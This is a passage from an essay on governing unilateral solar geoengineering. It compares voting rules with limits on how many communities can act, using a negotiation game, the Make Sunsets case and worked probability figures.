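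Payment works less well if the obstacle is distrust. GSMinfo's Ukrainian article *Вчені змоделювали, що буде, якщо людство спробує охолодити Землю* describes a game at Queen Mary University of London in which academics, military officers and former officials negotiated over solar geoengineering. The teams playing the United States and China rejected any rule that might limit their own research or help the other. Reports of suspicious research flights led to accusations, some of them groundless, and the talks broke down. News of climate disasters in later rounds hardly changed anyone's position, and the players never reached an agreement. The game's events were invented, but if Horton is right that only the United States and China could defy the rest of the world, a rule they rejected would bind only countries that diplomacy could probably have stopped anyway.

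Small actors can avoid a ban by moving. In 2022 Make Sunsets launched balloons from Mexico without permission, and when the Mexican government said it would ban solar geoengineering experiments, the company continued in the United States. A ban in one country, or in one state such as Florida, leaves the decision to the most permissive place.

### How narrow the shared rule can be

A community could accept a vote on cooling the planet without accepting one on its schools, religion or taxes. The shared rule could cover only acts that a single community can carry out, that would affect everybody, and that nobody could undo in time. The central body would then need far fewer powers than a general government, which would limit the harm if somebody abused them.

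It is hard to decide which activities a shared rule should cover. Parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity have agreed to what amounts to a moratorium on large-scale geoengineering, but it does not clearly forbid small commercial research, and IO+ calls this a legal grey area. A rule that covered every balloon would be unreasonable. For sulphur, the parties could set a limit in tonnes a year, well below the amount that would change the temperature, and let each community decide on anything smaller. Such a limit depends on measurement, and Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, suggests that engineered particles could help to develop the tools that any decision would need.

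Other technologies have no such number, so somebody must judge whether an act has global reach. If each community judges its own acts, some of the danger returns. Suppose a community has a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly thinking a harmful act good, and a separate 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that it would affect nobody else. If it makes both mistakes, which happens 2.5 per cent of the time, it skips the vote and goes ahead. The chance that at least one of five communities goes ahead this way is 12 per cent, four times the risk from the vote. If enthusiasm for an act always made people underrate its reach, the two mistakes would always occur together and the risk would return to 57.8 per cent.

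One remedy is to let any member demand a vote on another member's plan. An act would then escape a vote only if all four other communities failed to notice how far its effects would reach, and the chance of that is 0.06 per cent. That figure assumes they know about the plan. A laboratory is easier to hide than a fleet of a hundred aircraft, and the scientists with the airborne HIV could not put their discovery to a vote without describing it. This narrow voting rule therefore suits large, visible acts such as cooling the planet much better than dangerous knowledge.

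A member that could demand a vote on anything might also use the power to harass communities it disliked. Alexander's worry about loose definitions of harm applies here, since almost any way of life affects outsiders. A written list of covered acts, which members could extend only by a large majority, would make such harassment harder, but members would be slower to react to inventions not on the list.

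### Limiting how many can act

The world could reduce the number of communities able to act, as it has tried to do with nuclear weapons, instead of changing how they decide. The next table compares the two approaches for well-meant mistakes and for accidents. Its figures are based on an e of 15.9 per cent and a p of 1 per cent per century for each community able to act. Here p covers only accidents.

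| Who can act, and who must approve | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act goes ahead | Accident in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five can act, each decides alone | 57.8% | 99.99% | 4.9% |
| Five can act, three of the five must approve | 3.1% | 96.9% | 4.9% |
| Two can act, each decides alone | 29.2% | 97.5% | 2.0% |
| Two can act, both must approve | 2.5% | 70.8% | 2.0% |
| Two can act, three of all five must approve | 3.1% | 96.9% | 2.0% |
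| One can act and decides alone | 15.9% | 84.1% | 1.0% |

Even a single community that wanted the best for everyone would mistakenly go ahead with the harmful act five times as often as a majority of five communities, because it would have only its own opinion to go on. Voting does not prevent accidents or stop people who intend harm and would ignore the result. Those risks depend only on how many communities are able to act and how careful they are.

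A voting rule needs the agreement of everyone able to act, while limits on materials or equipment can work on people who never agreed to them, as long as their suppliers cooperate. But limits can leave other communities dependent on the few that can still act. If only the United States and China could cool the planet, other countries would be safer from rash neighbours but would depend on two governments that had never promised to consult them. The arrangement that does well in every column of the table limits the means to act to two communities and gives all five a vote, which requires the two strongest members to accept majority decisions they could defy.
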